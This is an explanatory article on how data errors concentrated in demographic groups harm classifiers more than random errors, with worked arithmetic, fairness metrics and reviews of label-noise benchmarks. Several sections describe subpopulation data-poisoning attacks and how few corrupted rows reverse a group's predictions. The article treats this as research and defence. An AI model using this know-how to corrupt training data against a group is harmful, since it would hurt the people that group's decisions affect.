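# Data Errors Concentrated in Demographic Groups: How They Harm Machine Learning More Than Random Errors

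## What concentrated data errors are and where they come from

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. A training algorithm derives the classifier's rules from past cases, which usually come as a table. Each row describes one person. Each feature is a column that records one kind of fact about people, such as age, job or income, and another column, the label, holds the answer the classifier should learn to give. Training adjusts the classifier until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and researchers then test it on rows they kept out of training. The training algorithm has no information beyond the table, so a wrong label carries as much weight as a right one.

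Tables about people nearly always contain errors, and the damage depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are. Random errors are equally likely in every row. Concentrated errors fall mainly on rows that match a pattern of attributes, labels or both. Often the pattern defines a subpopulation, or group, whose rows share certain attribute values, such as women over 60. Suppose a bank holds 10,000 loan records and 500 of them, or 5%, have the wrong label. If the errors are random, about 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. If all 500 fall on a group of 1,000 women over 60, half of that group's labels are wrong and no one else's are. Researchers who corrupt a dataset on purpose to measure the effect first set an error budget, which is the largest share of training rows they may corrupt.

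Most of the research deals with three types of error. A label flip replaces a correct yes-or-no label by its opposite. A missing value is an empty cell. Many training algorithms cannot handle one, so analysts either delete the row or fill the cell with an estimate such as the column's average, which statisticians call imputation. Selection bias removes whole rows, and removes some kinds of rows more often than others. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, give the example of a medical dataset that loses some of its female patients through a computer error in the gynaecological ward. ("Pipeline" is the engineers' word for the whole sequence of cleaning, preparing and training that turns raw data into a model.)

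The types can occur together. In a policing example from the same paper, patrols determine which neighbourhoods produce records, and the label "committed a crime" in those records is wrong more often for some groups than for others. Features can also be present but inaccurate. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, distinguish the errors that past decision makers put into the labels from errors in measuring the features of disadvantaged people.

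### Three kinds of missing value

Statisticians classify missing values by what determines whether a cell is empty. For example, a bank might have 1,000 loan applicants. The 800 applicants under 60 earn $50,000 on average. Half of the 200 applicants over 60 earn $40,000, and the other half earn $20,000. The true average income of all the applicants is $46,000.

If a faulty scanner loses one income in ten, regardless of whose it is, the values are missing completely at random. The bank has less data, but the remaining incomes still average about $46,000, and the average within each age group also stays about right.

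Now suppose the scanner works, but applicants over 60 fill in a separate paper form, and half of their incomes never reach the database, regardless of how much they earn. These values are called "missing at random", which confusingly means that the gaps depend only on things the bank has recorded, in this case age. The average recorded income rises to about $47,800. An analyst can correct this because the older applicants' recorded incomes still average $30,000 and the analyst knows how many older applicants there are.

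Finally, suppose that the older applicants who earn $20,000 leave the income box blank out of embarrassment. These values are missing not at random, which means that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Every recorded income for applicants over 60 is now $40,000, the overall average rises to about $48,900, and the error can't be detected from the table alone. Zhu and colleagues describe a more severe case in which the missing value is the label. Repayment outcomes are missing with 95% probability for minority applicants whom the bank rejected, and are never missing for other applicants.

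Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) note in *Fairness and Missing Values* that a statistical test can rule out data being "missing completely at random", but no test can tell "missing at random" from "missing not at random", because the evidence is in the missing values themselves. Knowing how the gaps arose helps more. Some respondents give up halfway through a questionnaire, decline a private question, or give an unreadable answer. Other gaps are there by design, because the question did not apply.

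### The same distinction for wrong labels

Label errors can be classified in much the same way. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025), a benchmark of label errors in 15 datasets, defines each kind by the probability that a row's label flips. Four of these kinds cover most of the label errors discussed below.

| Kind of label error | Probability of a flip | Example from Jackson and colleagues |
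|---|---|---|
| Random | The same for every row | A clerk mistypes whether a borrower is likely to repay |
| Class-dependent | Differs between true "yes" and true "no" | Households that receive food stamps appear as non-recipients more often than the reverse |
| Feature- or group-dependent | Above zero only where a feature has a certain value | Poor patients with little access to care get a wrong hypertension label |
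| Combined | Depends on the group and on the true label | Clinicians record diabetes in heavy patients who do not have it, and seldom make the opposite mistake |

The condition can combine two features, such as being elderly and poor, or it can change over time, as when old paper records contain more mistakes than recent ones.

Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, define group-dependent label bias using the probability of each recorded label given each true label. Labels are biased if any of these probabilities is different for some group than for the whole population. If a hospital records 5% of men with heart disease as healthy and 20% of women with heart disease as healthy, its labels are biased, even if it never records a healthy person as ill.

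Missing values are easier to detect than flipped labels, because anyone can count the empty cells in a table, overall or by group, while a flipped label looks exactly like a correct one. When the chance of a flip depends on the true label, the error again depends on a value that nobody has.

### The Adult dataset

A large share of the experiments in this field use Adult, a table of American incomes. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared it from census data and donated it to a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, in 1996. It has 48,842 rows and 14 features, including age, sex and race, for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced the data to the 1994 Current Population Survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used Adult.

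They also found that Adult's $50,000 income threshold affects how to read accuracy on the dataset. In 1994 an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, but at the 88th for Black Americans and the 89th for women. Nearly all Black and female rows therefore carry the label "no". A standard logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reaches 85% accuracy overall, 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women. Predicting "no" for every woman would be right about nine times in ten, so a model can have high accuracy for women on Adult and still miss many of the women who earn more than $50,000.

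Adult has natural errors. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counts 3,620 rows (7.41%) with missing values. Many researchers delete these rows, which leaves 45,222. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found missing values in three columns (type of employer, occupation and native country), and their test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the values were missing completely at random. They consider all three columns strongly related to the protected attributes, race and sex, so deleting the incomplete rows may change the mix of people in the data. Nobody has a verified, error-free copy of Adult, so "clean" Adult data in an experiment is only data to which the researchers have not yet added errors.

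### Measuring a classifier, overall and by group

This example uses twelve invented people to define the measures that later experiments use. The task, taken from the Adult dataset, is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. The score is the classifier's estimate of how likely that is, and the classifier predicts "yes" when the score is above 0.5.

| Person | Sex | Earns over $50,000 | Score | Prediction |
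|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | Man | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |
| 3 | Man | No | 0.80 | Yes |
| 4 | Man | No | 0.60 | Yes |
| 5 | Man | No | 0.30 | No |
| 6 | Man | No | 0.10 | No |
| 7 | Woman | Yes | 0.85 | Yes |
| 8 | Woman | Yes | 0.40 | No |
| 9 | Woman | No | 0.55 | Yes |
| 10 | Woman | No | 0.35 | No |
| 11 | Woman | No | 0.20 | No |
| 12 | Woman | No | 0.15 | No |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here 8 of 12, or 0.67. A classifier that predicted "no" for everyone would also score 0.67, so accuracy alone is not very informative when one label is rare.

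F1 reveals that failure. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of "yes" predictions that are correct (3 of 6), and recall, the share of true "yes" cases that the classifier finds (3 of 4). Here, F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6. A classifier that always predicts "no" finds none of the true "yes" cases, so its F1 is 0.

AUC (area under the curve) depends only on the order of the scores, not on the 0.5 cut-off. It is the probability that a random true "yes" case has a higher score than a random true "no" case. The table contains 4 × 8 = 32 such pairs. The high earner has the higher score in 28 of them, so the AUC is 28/32 = 0.875. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and one below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank people in the wrong order.

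Researchers compare groups by computing rates for each one. The true positive rate, also called recall, is 2 of 2 for men and 1 of 2 for women. The difference, 0.5, is the equal opportunity gap. The false positive rate, which is the share of true "no" cases for which the classifier predicts "yes", is 2 of 4 for men and 1 of 4 for women, a difference of 0.25. The equalized odds gap is based on both differences. Some researchers report the larger one (0.5 here) and others the average (0.375), so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Accuracy is 4 of 6 for both men and women, so comparing accuracy alone would not reveal that the classifier treats them differently.

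### Do real errors cluster?

The broadest evidence that data errors follow patterns concerns missing values. Zhu and colleagues analysed 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. For each column, they tried to predict from the other attributes whether a cell was empty. The predictions reached an F1 score above 0.9 in 91% of the columns. Cells missing completely at random would be unpredictable, so this is a good reason to doubt experiments that delete cells at random and treat the result as realistic.

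The result is much weaker evidence about demographic groups, because the "other attributes" need not be demographic. In Adult, most people who lack a type of employer also lack an occupation, so one gap predicts the other without using race or sex. Even when a demographic attribute predicts the gap, the gap may be harmless. If a survey asks only adults about work, age perfectly predicts which cells are empty, and no information has been lost. The F1 figure also needs some caution, because if 95% of a column is empty, guessing "empty" every time gives an F1 of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues present the result in a figure caption, without a baseline that would show how many columns are like that.

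In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues tested whether five common error detectors flagged different shares of privileged and disadvantaged groups, by sex, race and age, in five datasets, including Adult. Missing values were more frequent in the disadvantaged group in 4 of 6 comparisons, and in 2 of 3 when they combined two attributes, for example comparing Black women with white men. The results for outliers, or extreme values, depended on the detector. Suspected label errors were usually more frequent in the privileged group. The researchers concluded that their results neither support nor conclusively refute the idea that data about marginalised people contain more errors.

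The finding on missing values is the most trustworthy here, because empty cells can be observed directly, while label errors had to be guessed by software that fits a classifier to the given labels and flags those that look out of place. Guha and colleagues suspect that such tools mainly detect the kinds of error that affect the majority. If so, the tools could miss errors in a group whose labels are consistently wrong.

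Finding out whether label errors are concentrated in certain groups requires people to check the labels, and some have done this in medicine. Hospitals hold millions of X-rays with written reports, and developers use language software to turn the reports into labels for training image classifiers. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) compared four such tools with the judgement of three radiologists on 14 chest conditions. Overall accuracy was between 83% and 94%, depending on the tool and the hospital data, but errors varied with age. Three of the tools did worst on patients over 80, with a mean error rate of 15.8%, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4, did worst on patients aged 60 to 80, with an error rate of 8.3%. An image classifier trained on these labels would therefore learn from less accurate labels for older patients than for younger ones.

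In other cases, the error comes from the people who made the original decisions. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that doctors underdiagnose heart disease in women more often than in men, and are more likely to misdiagnose these women with a mental health condition. They also cite a finding that Black patients in emergency departments are less likely than white patients to receive opioid painkillers, even after adjustment for the level of pain. Unlike a misdiagnosis, a record of who received a painkiller may be accurate. It becomes a wrong label when someone uses it to mean "needed a painkiller", and checking the records for mistakes would not reveal this error.

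Plausible causes of group-dependent errors are easier to find than counts of them. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible causes in medical imaging: a poor scanner in an under-resourced clinic, a less experienced radiologist at a hospital that serves one community, and software that misreads reports in some languages. For their own experiment, however, the researchers flipped the labels themselves. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) also uses synthetic errors and lists this as a limitation. Such experiments are the norm in the field. They can show what concentrated errors would do to a classifier, but not how common those errors are in any particular hospital or bank.

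### Accident and attack

Suppose 400 loan applicants over 60 are labeled "defaulted" even though they repaid their loans. A clerk could have misread a form, or someone could have mislabeled them deliberately so that the bank would turn older people away. The second case is data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to change how the trained model behaves. Training on these labels produces the same classifier in both cases.

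What differs is the kind of pattern to expect. Accidents follow the process that produced the data, so they tend to line up with a form, a branch, a scanner or a period, and a short description often covers them. An attacker chooses rows for their effect and usually wants to escape notice. Zhu and colleagues observe that poisoning methods therefore keep each change hard to perceive, with no requirement that the changes resemble realistic data problems. An attacker may also add invented rows, which a misread form would not do. (Their own system, SAVAGE, searches for the most harmful errors that a user considers realistic, so "adversarial" in their title refers to the worst case and implies no attacker.)

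Accidental errors and attacks also require different remedies. If the errors were accidental, a bank can redesign the form, check the affected records against the original documents, and expect the problem to stay fixed. After an attack, it has to find out who could write to the database, distrust all other data from the same source, and assume that the next attempt will look different.

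## Why the same number of wrong labels does more harm in one group

The effect is easy to calculate for a very simple classifier that sorts the training rows into bins of similar people, such as low-income renters over 60, and predicts the more common label in each bin, "yes" or "no", for everyone in it. Errors spread randomly across the bins seldom change which label is more common, but the same number concentrated in one bin can, and the classifier then gets most of the people in that bin wrong.

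### How a majority reverses

Let η be the share of people in a bin whose true label is "yes", and let ρ be the probability that a label flips. The recorded "yes" labels are the true ones that survived, η(1 − ρ), plus the true "no" labels that flipped, (1 − η)ρ:

recorded share of "yes" = η(1 − ρ) + (1 − η)ρ = η − ρ(2η − 1)

If 80% of the people in a bin are true "yes" cases and 5% of the labels flip, the recorded share is 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.77, and the classifier still predicts "yes". Subtracting one half from both sides gives the general rule:

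recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½)

Flips shrink the majority label's lead to 90% of its original size when the flip rate ρ is 5%, and to 20% when ρ is 40%. The majority label changes only when ρ exceeds 50%. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) derived a more general formula that lets the flip rate vary from person to person and between true "yes" and true "no" labels.

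The threshold of one half is a classical result that also applies beyond bins. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, trace the standard model of random flips to Angluin and Laird (1988) and note that many fast algorithms can still learn to arbitrarily high accuracy at any flip rate below one half. Manwani and Sastry (2011) show in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* that if a classifier is wrong about a share R of the true labels, it disagrees with a share ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R of the labels after random flips at rate ρ. With 5% random flips, a classifier with a true error of 10% appears to have an error of 14%, and one with a true error of 20% appears to have an error of 23%. Training still picks the more accurate classifier because its measured error is still lower.

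All of this depends on ρ being below one half in every bin. An overall error rate of 5% doesn't guarantee that.

A hypothetical dataset has 10,000 rows, divided into bins of at least a few hundred rows each, and everyone in a bin has the same true label. Women over 60 account for 800 rows and have their own bins. A classifier that predicts each bin's majority label is right about everyone when trained on correct labels. If 500 labels flip at random, about 40 of them belong to women over 60, which is 5% of the group's labels. No bin's majority changes, so accuracy stays at 100%. If all 500 flips are instead spread evenly across the group, 62.5% of its labels are wrong, the majority in each of its bins reverses, and accuracy for the group falls to 0%. Overall accuracy is still 92%, because the other 9,200 people are unaffected.

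Neural networks can behave as if they had explicit bins. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, found that an image network's output resembles the mix of labels among the training images most similar to the one it is classifying. They changed 20% of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network still reached about 100% accuracy when they spread the changes at random, but only about 80% when they relabelled whole clusters of similar images, because it misclassified test images that fell in those clusters.

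### At most two wrong predictions per flipped label

The group in the example lost 800 correct predictions to 500 flipped labels, and 401 flips would have been enough. Reversing the prediction for a bin of n people who all have the same correct label takes just over n/2 flips and makes all n predictions wrong. The number of lost predictions can therefore approach twice the number of flips, but for this classifier it can't go higher.

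When the true labels in a bin are more mixed, it takes fewer wrong labels to reverse the majority, but the reversal also loses fewer correct predictions. Suppose 640 of the 800 women are true "yes" cases and 160 are true "no" cases. Flipping slightly more than 240 labels from "yes" to "no" reverses the majority. The classifier then predicts "no" for all 800 women and is right about 160 of them instead of 640. That is a loss of 480 correct predictions, again about twice the number of flipped labels. This calculation assumes that the group is as common among the people the classifier will be used on as it was in the training data. If it is more common, the loss is larger.

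Adding a wrong row shrinks the correct label's lead by one vote. Flipping a label shrinks it by two, because it also removes a vote from the correct label. Reversing the clear-cut group of 800 therefore takes 801 added rows, or about one wrong row per lost prediction.

A better algorithm can't avoid these limits in the worst case. Blanc and colleagues compare two adversaries who can each rewrite a share of the training rows, which η now denotes. If the adversary chooses the rows, the lowest error that any fixed decision rule can guarantee is 2η. If the rows are a random subset, it is η/(1 − η), because the adversary can't single out the group's correct rows for removal and has to outnumber them instead. When η is 5%, these errors are 10% and about 5.3%. They add that random decision rules can do somewhat better.

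Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) proved a related result in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* for classifiers that decide group by group. If a dataset of n rows contains k separate groups, an attacker can defeat every such classifier by adding at most n/k wrong rows. This is enough because the smallest group has at most n/k rows, and once a group has as many wrong rows as right ones, there is no way to tell from the data which are right.

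A bin-by-bin classifier can lose at most about 10% of its accuracy when up to 5% of the labels are flipped. A much larger loss in an experiment must involve another mechanism. There are three: imputation, where missing values in one group distort the estimates used to fill gaps elsewhere; parameters shared by several groups; and measures such as AUC that don't depend on majority labels.

### How the damage spreads to other groups

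Most classifiers don't treat each group separately. A linear model gives each feature one weight and uses it for everyone, so wrong labels in one group can change predictions for people whose own labels were correct.

In the simplest case, a bank uses a single credit-score cut-off to decide who gets a loan. Suppose that applicants who score 600 or more repay their loans and everyone else defaults. Of 10,000 past applicants, 900 scored between 600 and 620, and 500 of these were women over 60, spread evenly across that range. The records wrongly list all 500 women as defaulters. A cut-off of 600 conflicts with 500 recorded labels and a cut-off of 620 with only 400, so the trained model uses 620. It would turn away all 900 applicants, including 400 who aren't in the group and whose labels were correct.

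A more flexible model could set a separate cut-off for women over 60. It would still turn away the 500 women but nobody else, so overall accuracy would be 95% instead of 91%.

Jagielski and colleagues found a similar effect in an image classifier. They added incorrect training examples to clusters of similar pictures, roughly as many as each cluster already had. In the five worst-affected clusters, the error rate rose by an average of 33 percentage points in a small network and 62 points in a large one. Outside the attacked cluster, it rose by only 1.4 and 1.3 points, respectively. They suggest that larger models may learn more group-specific boundaries.

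With the shared cut-off, each flipped label still adds fewer than two wrong predictions, because training in that example only counts mistakes. Most real algorithms instead minimise a penalty that depends on how far each prediction is from the label, so rows with extreme values have more influence.

For example, suppose a linear model predicts "yes" when w × x is positive, where x is how far a person's savings are above or below a reference level. For 9,500 people, x is 1 or −1, and for 500 business owners, it is 20 or −20. The true label is "yes" whenever x is positive. If "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, least squares sets w to the sum of x × label, divided by the sum of x². With correct labels, the first sum is 9,500 + 500 × 20 = 19,500, so w is positive and every prediction is right. If all 500 business owners have the wrong label, that sum is 9,500 − 10,000 = −500, so w is negative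 and the model is wrong about all 10,000 people. If 500 randomly chosen people had the wrong label instead, the sum would be about 17,550 and no prediction would change. Logistic regression gives w the same sign in this example. The numbers are extreme, and capping large values of x would prevent this failure, but models of this kind have no general limit of two lost predictions per flip.

Shared weights can also cause harm when every group's error rate is below one half. Manwani and Sastry placed 36 points around a circle, labelled "yes" in the upper half and "no" in the lower half, and fitted a straight line through the centre by least squares. Flipping every label with the same probability ρ multiplies the line's weights by 1 − 2ρ without moving the line. When they instead gave 12 points a 40% chance of flipping and the others none, the line tilted by about 19 degrees and misclassified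 four points, two of which had no chance of a flip. A classifier that took the majority label at each point would, on average, have made no mistakes.

Random errors can also harm models with shared weights. Manwani and Sastry tested several linear methods on iris flower measurements. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the accuracy of a support vector machine (a method that looks for a wide gap between the classes) fell from 98.7% to 89.5%, and that of logistic regression fell from 98.7% to 91.7%. Least squares lost only about one point. Cannings and Fan (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, found that support vector machines are robust to wrong labels under certain conditions, while linear discriminant analysis, another linear method, usually fails to reach the best possible accuracy unless the two labels are equally common. Researchers therefore have to measure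 the baseline harm from random errors for each model rather than assume it is zero.

### When concentration makes no difference

Concentrated errors can be too few to reverse any majority. If the 500 wrong labels fall evenly on a group of 2,000 people with clear-cut labels, a quarter of the group's labels are wrong, but the bin-by-bin classifier makes the same predictions as before. In general, if 5% of all labels are wrong, evenly spread errors can't reverse the majorities in a clear-cut group that makes up more than 10% of the data. In very large groups, concentration barely changes the error rate. If all 500 errors fall in a group of 9,000, its error rate is 5.6%, compared with 5% if they fall at random on all 10,000 people.

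Wrong labels also do little harm to some groups because the model can't separate them from similar people with correct labels. In the cut-off example, suppose that 600 applicants outside the group, instead of 400, scored between 600 and 620. Moving the cut-off to 620 would then make 600 more predictions disagree with their labels and only 500 more agree. Training therefore keeps the cut-off at 600, and the women over 60 get correct predictions even though all their labels in that range are wrong. Shared parameters can thus prevent harm to a group or spread it to others, depending on how many similar people have correct labels.

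In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked thousands of groups in artificial datasets and counted the added rows needed to make a linear support vector machine misclassify half of each group. In one dataset whose two classes were easy to separate, the number ranged across four groups from just over 5% of the training set's size to just under 36%. Two of these groups were similar in size and distance from the decision boundary, and both were classified perfectly before the attack, yet one required twice as many added rows as the other.

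The best predictor of how easy a group was to attack was how much worse a model has to fit the clean data as a whole to misclassify that group. If the fit only has to get slightly worse, the group is vulnerable. A group's size, its accuracy and the model's loss on it did not predict vulnerability on their own. The fit measure also worked for 2,736 groups in the Adult dataset. These were deliberate attacks with optimised rows, so the percentages don't apply to accidental label flips, but the finding about neighbours should still apply.

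### Why AUC can fall further than accuracy

AUC depends on how a classifier ranks people, and wrong labels can change the order of two bins without reversing the majority label in either. This matters most when one label is rare.

Suppose a disease affects 4% of 5,000 older patients and 2% of 5,000 younger patients, and a model uses the recorded rate in each age group as the patient's score. It ranks older patients higher, and its AUC is 0.59. Now suppose 101 of the 200 ill older patients are wrongly labeled "healthy", which makes 1% of all labels wrong. The recorded rate for older patients falls just below 2%, so the model ranks younger patients higher, and its AUC on correct labels drops to 0.41, which is worse than chance. Accuracy stays at 97% because the model predicts "healthy" for everyone in both cases. If the 101 wrong labels had been spread randomly across all 10,000 patients, the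 recorded rates would have been about 4.9% and 3.0%, and the model would still have ranked older patients higher.

Menon and colleagues proved that uneven flips can change the ranking in this way, and identified a class of errors that preserves it. Roughly, the errors must be most common where the true answer is most uncertain, as when doctors disagree mainly about borderline cases. They also showed that the protection at a threshold of one half doesn't extend to other thresholds. If a bank approves only applicants with at least a 70% chance of repaying, flips can move an applicant's estimated chance across 70% even when there are far too few to change which outcome is more common among similar applicants. Measures such as F1, whose best threshold is usually not one half, are vulnerable for the same reason.

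### Why overall accuracy can hide the damage

Let β be the group's share of the test data. Overall accuracy is an average:

overall accuracy = β × accuracy in the group + (1 − β) × accuracy elsewhere

If the damage is limited to the group, the second term doesn't change, and overall accuracy can fall by at most β. In the 10,000-row example, β is 8%, and a complete failure in the group lowers overall accuracy by exactly 8 points. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, a complete failure lowers it by at most one point, which is easy to mistake for normal variation between training runs.

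Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, applied this limit to a neural network that identifies vehicles from street recordings made in Melbourne. Of about 9,600 clips, 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, 0.5% of the dataset. The retrained network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, on average over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The target was a class of vehicle, not a demographic group, but the arithmetic is the same.

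The 48 mislabelled clips were only about 26% of the trucks in the training set, well short of half. They probably did more harm among trucks because some trucks sound like cars, and there are far more cars. If trucks made up 60% of a set of similar-sounding clips, relabelling 26% of those trucks as cars would leave about 44% of the set labelled "truck", and the majority label would change to "car".

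The limit is arithmetic and holds for any model, but the experiment is weaker evidence. Dahme reports that the original network mistook almost no trucks for cars. If it identified them correctly, misclassifying 95.7% of them after the relabelling should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but Dahme reports no loss. The original accuracy was also only about three points higher than calling every vehicle a car would achieve, so the network may already have been poor at recognising the rarer vehicles. In another run, Dahme reports 192 relabelled trucks, which is more than the roughly 182 in the training set.

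### Concentration and direction are different causes

Errors confined to one group often run in one direction, as when a clerk records repaid loans as unpaid but never the reverse. Confinement to a group and a consistent direction can each do harm without the other. If the true share of "yes" is η and only "yes" labels flip, at rate ρ, the recorded share is η(1 − ρ), because no "no" labels flip to offset the loss. In a bin with 60% true "yes" cases, the majority label then changes to "no" once about 17% of the "yes" labels flip, which is 10% of all labels in the bin.

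The table shows what 300 flips do to 10,000 rows in ten equal bins, each with 60% true "yes" cases.

| Where the 300 flips fall | Any label can flip | Only "yes" labels flip |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over all ten bins | 59.4% "yes" in every bin | 57% "yes" in every bin |
| All in one bin | 54% "yes" in that bin | 30% "yes" in that bin |

With this many flips, a majority reverses only if the flips are both concentrated in one bin and in the same direction. With more flips, either property alone can be enough. If 1,010 "yes" labels flip, spread evenly over the ten bins, every majority reverses and overall accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. If 600 labels flip in one bin, regardless of whether they are "yes" or "no", its recorded share of "yes" drops to 48% and its majority reverses.

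The difference is easier to see with more than two classes. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculated the error rate at which accuracy collapses. With ten classes, it is 90% if a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine, because the correct label remains the most common until then. It is 50% if all the errors in a class get the same wrong label. In their experiments on artificial data, errors that depended on the features did serious damage at rates of 10% to 20%. The worst errors affected the most typical members of a class, far from any boundary, and gave them all the most plausible wrong label.

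The MNIST experiment by Drory and colleagues concentrated the errors in clusters and also gave every image in a relabelled cluster the same wrong label, so either could have caused the harm. They also ran a comparison in which each class had one fixed wrong label but the errors were spread at random. The networks resisted these errors until the rate approached 50%, so concentration can explain the loss of accuracy at 20% in a way that the fixed wrong label can't. Researchers who compare random flips with one-way flips in a single group need this extra condition to measure how much of the harm comes from concentrating the errors in that group.

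## What experiments show about label errors in groups

The Fault Lines benchmark is one of the broadest tests on real tabular data. Jackson and colleagues corrupted the training labels in 15 datasets on subjects such as health, credit, voting and income, and compared 22 kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to large neural networks. The smallest dataset had 2,220 training rows and the largest had about four million.

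The benchmark has six kinds of label error, including random, class-dependent and group-dependent errors. The other three depend on two conditions at once, on either of two conditions, or on time or context.

Most of the detailed experiments compare random errors with what Jackson and colleagues call "biased noise". It flips 30% of the labels in one chosen group, mostly in one direction, and leaves all other labels unchanged. Each group makes up 19% to 33% of the rows. Eight of the 15 groups are based on race, age or poverty. The others include patients with a high heart rate and survey respondents who left a question unanswered, so the averages don't describe demographic groups alone.

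Jackson and colleagues report that about 7% of rows were corrupted on average, ranging from 5.7% to 9.99%. Those two extremes are exactly 30% of the size of the affected group, which is correct only if 30% of all the group's labels were flipped. In the Hypertension dataset, however, only the "yes" labels of poor people could flip. In the Hospital Mortality dataset, most flips changed a death to a survival, but deaths make up only about 8% of all rows, less than the 9% needed to mislabel 30% of a group that makes up 30% of the data. Some datasets therefore probably contain fewer wrong labels than reported, which would make each wrong label more harmful than the 7% figure implies.

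### Random errors cost more AUC than accuracy

The table shows average accuracy and AUC, both as percentages, for four of the models. CatBoost is a boosting model, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. ResNet is a neural network. FT Transformer is a neural network that uses attention to weight features differently for each row. Its averages cover only 13 datasets.

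| Model | Correct labels (accuracy / AUC) | 10–20% random flips | 30–40% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.06 / 83.95 | 84.88 / 81.92 | 83.61 / 78.77 |
| ResNet | 83.77 / 80.95 | 83.41 / 80.02 | 81.98 / 76.93 |
| FT Transformer | 85.05 / 82.44 | 85.02 / 81.08 | 84.01 / 80.98 |
| Support vector machine | 83.43 / 78.26 | 81.15 / 76.39 | 78.11 / 71.83 |

With 30–40% of the labels wrong, CatBoost lost 1.5 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUC, and ResNet lost 1.8 and 4.0. AUC fell more than accuracy for every model in the published table of averages, as expected, since "yes" cases are rare in several of the datasets.

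Jackson and colleagues conclude that the best models are robust to random flips at rates up to 40%, partly because the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant (p = 0.67). This is weak evidence of robustness because accuracy varies widely between datasets, and with only 15 of them the test failed to detect average differences of up to 5.9 percentage points. A test that compared accuracies within each dataset would have been more sensitive. The loss of accuracy became significant only at a flip rate of 50%, where the labels are no better than coin tosses.

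Performance fell most on datasets with many columns. Jackson and colleagues calculated 40 correlations between dataset characteristics and performance losses. Nine were significant, and all of them involved the number of columns or the ratio of columns to rows.

Random errors can also widen or narrow the gaps between groups. In College Scorecard, a dataset about American colleges, flipping 30% of the labels at random nearly doubled a support vector machine's equalized odds gap for veteran status, from 0.065 to 0.124. In the Hospital Readmission dataset, the same flip rate slightly narrowed the gap between racial groups.

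Vargas and Delgadillo (2026), in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, found a different pattern on four datasets, including Adult. They flipped up to 40% of the labels, the protected attribute values (sex or race), or both. Wrong labels reduced accuracy in three of the four datasets, while the gap between groups stayed about the same or shrank. Wrong values for sex or race hardly changed accuracy and tended to reduce the gap slightly.

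These results are hard to interpret because Vargas and Delgadillo added the errors before they set aside the test data. A classifier that predicts correctly for 85% of people matches only 57% of the test labels once 40% of them have been flipped, so accuracy would appear to fall sharply even if the predictions hadn't changed. Errors in recorded group membership similarly hide gaps between groups. If two groups are equally large and 40% of the people in each are recorded as members of the other, a true gap of 0.20 in their error rates is measured as 0.04. Vargas and Delgadillo warn that noise may make a classifier look fairer than it is.

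### The same number of errors in one group

Biased noise in about 7% of rows lowered ResNet's AUC by 4.4% on average. Random flips lowered it by only 1.1% when they affected 10–20% of rows, and by 5.0% when they affected 30–40%. For this model, it took around five times as many random errors to do similar damage.

Gaps between groups also widened. Across the 12 classifiers that Jackson and colleagues report in detail, the equal opportunity gap grew by an average of 0.216 and the equalized odds gap grew by up to 0.348. The precision gap grew by 0.102 in some models and hardly changed in others.

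In the comparison closest to a controlled experiment, Jackson and colleagues raised the number of wrong labels in the Hypertension data step by step. They put the errors at random in one series and among poor people in the other. Both series had the same overall error rate at each step, but CatBoost's accuracy fell notably faster when the errors were among poor people.

Both series had the same total number of errors, so the number of errors can't explain the difference. But the random flips went both ways, while the flips among poor people all changed "yes" to "no". Poverty may also help to predict hypertension, in which case the errors also distorted a useful feature. The benchmark's class-dependent errors could provide the missing comparison by flipping the same number of "yes" labels across the whole dataset.

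A little evidence suggests that the direction of label errors matters even when the errors aren't concentrated in particular groups. In tests for *ITBoost* (2026), a boosting method designed to resist noise, the performance of TabPFN, a neural network for tables, declined more sharply under severe one-sided label errors. But this result comes from a single dataset, and the paper used the tests to show the advantages of ITBoost, a rival to TabPFN.

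### AUC and group gaps can move separately

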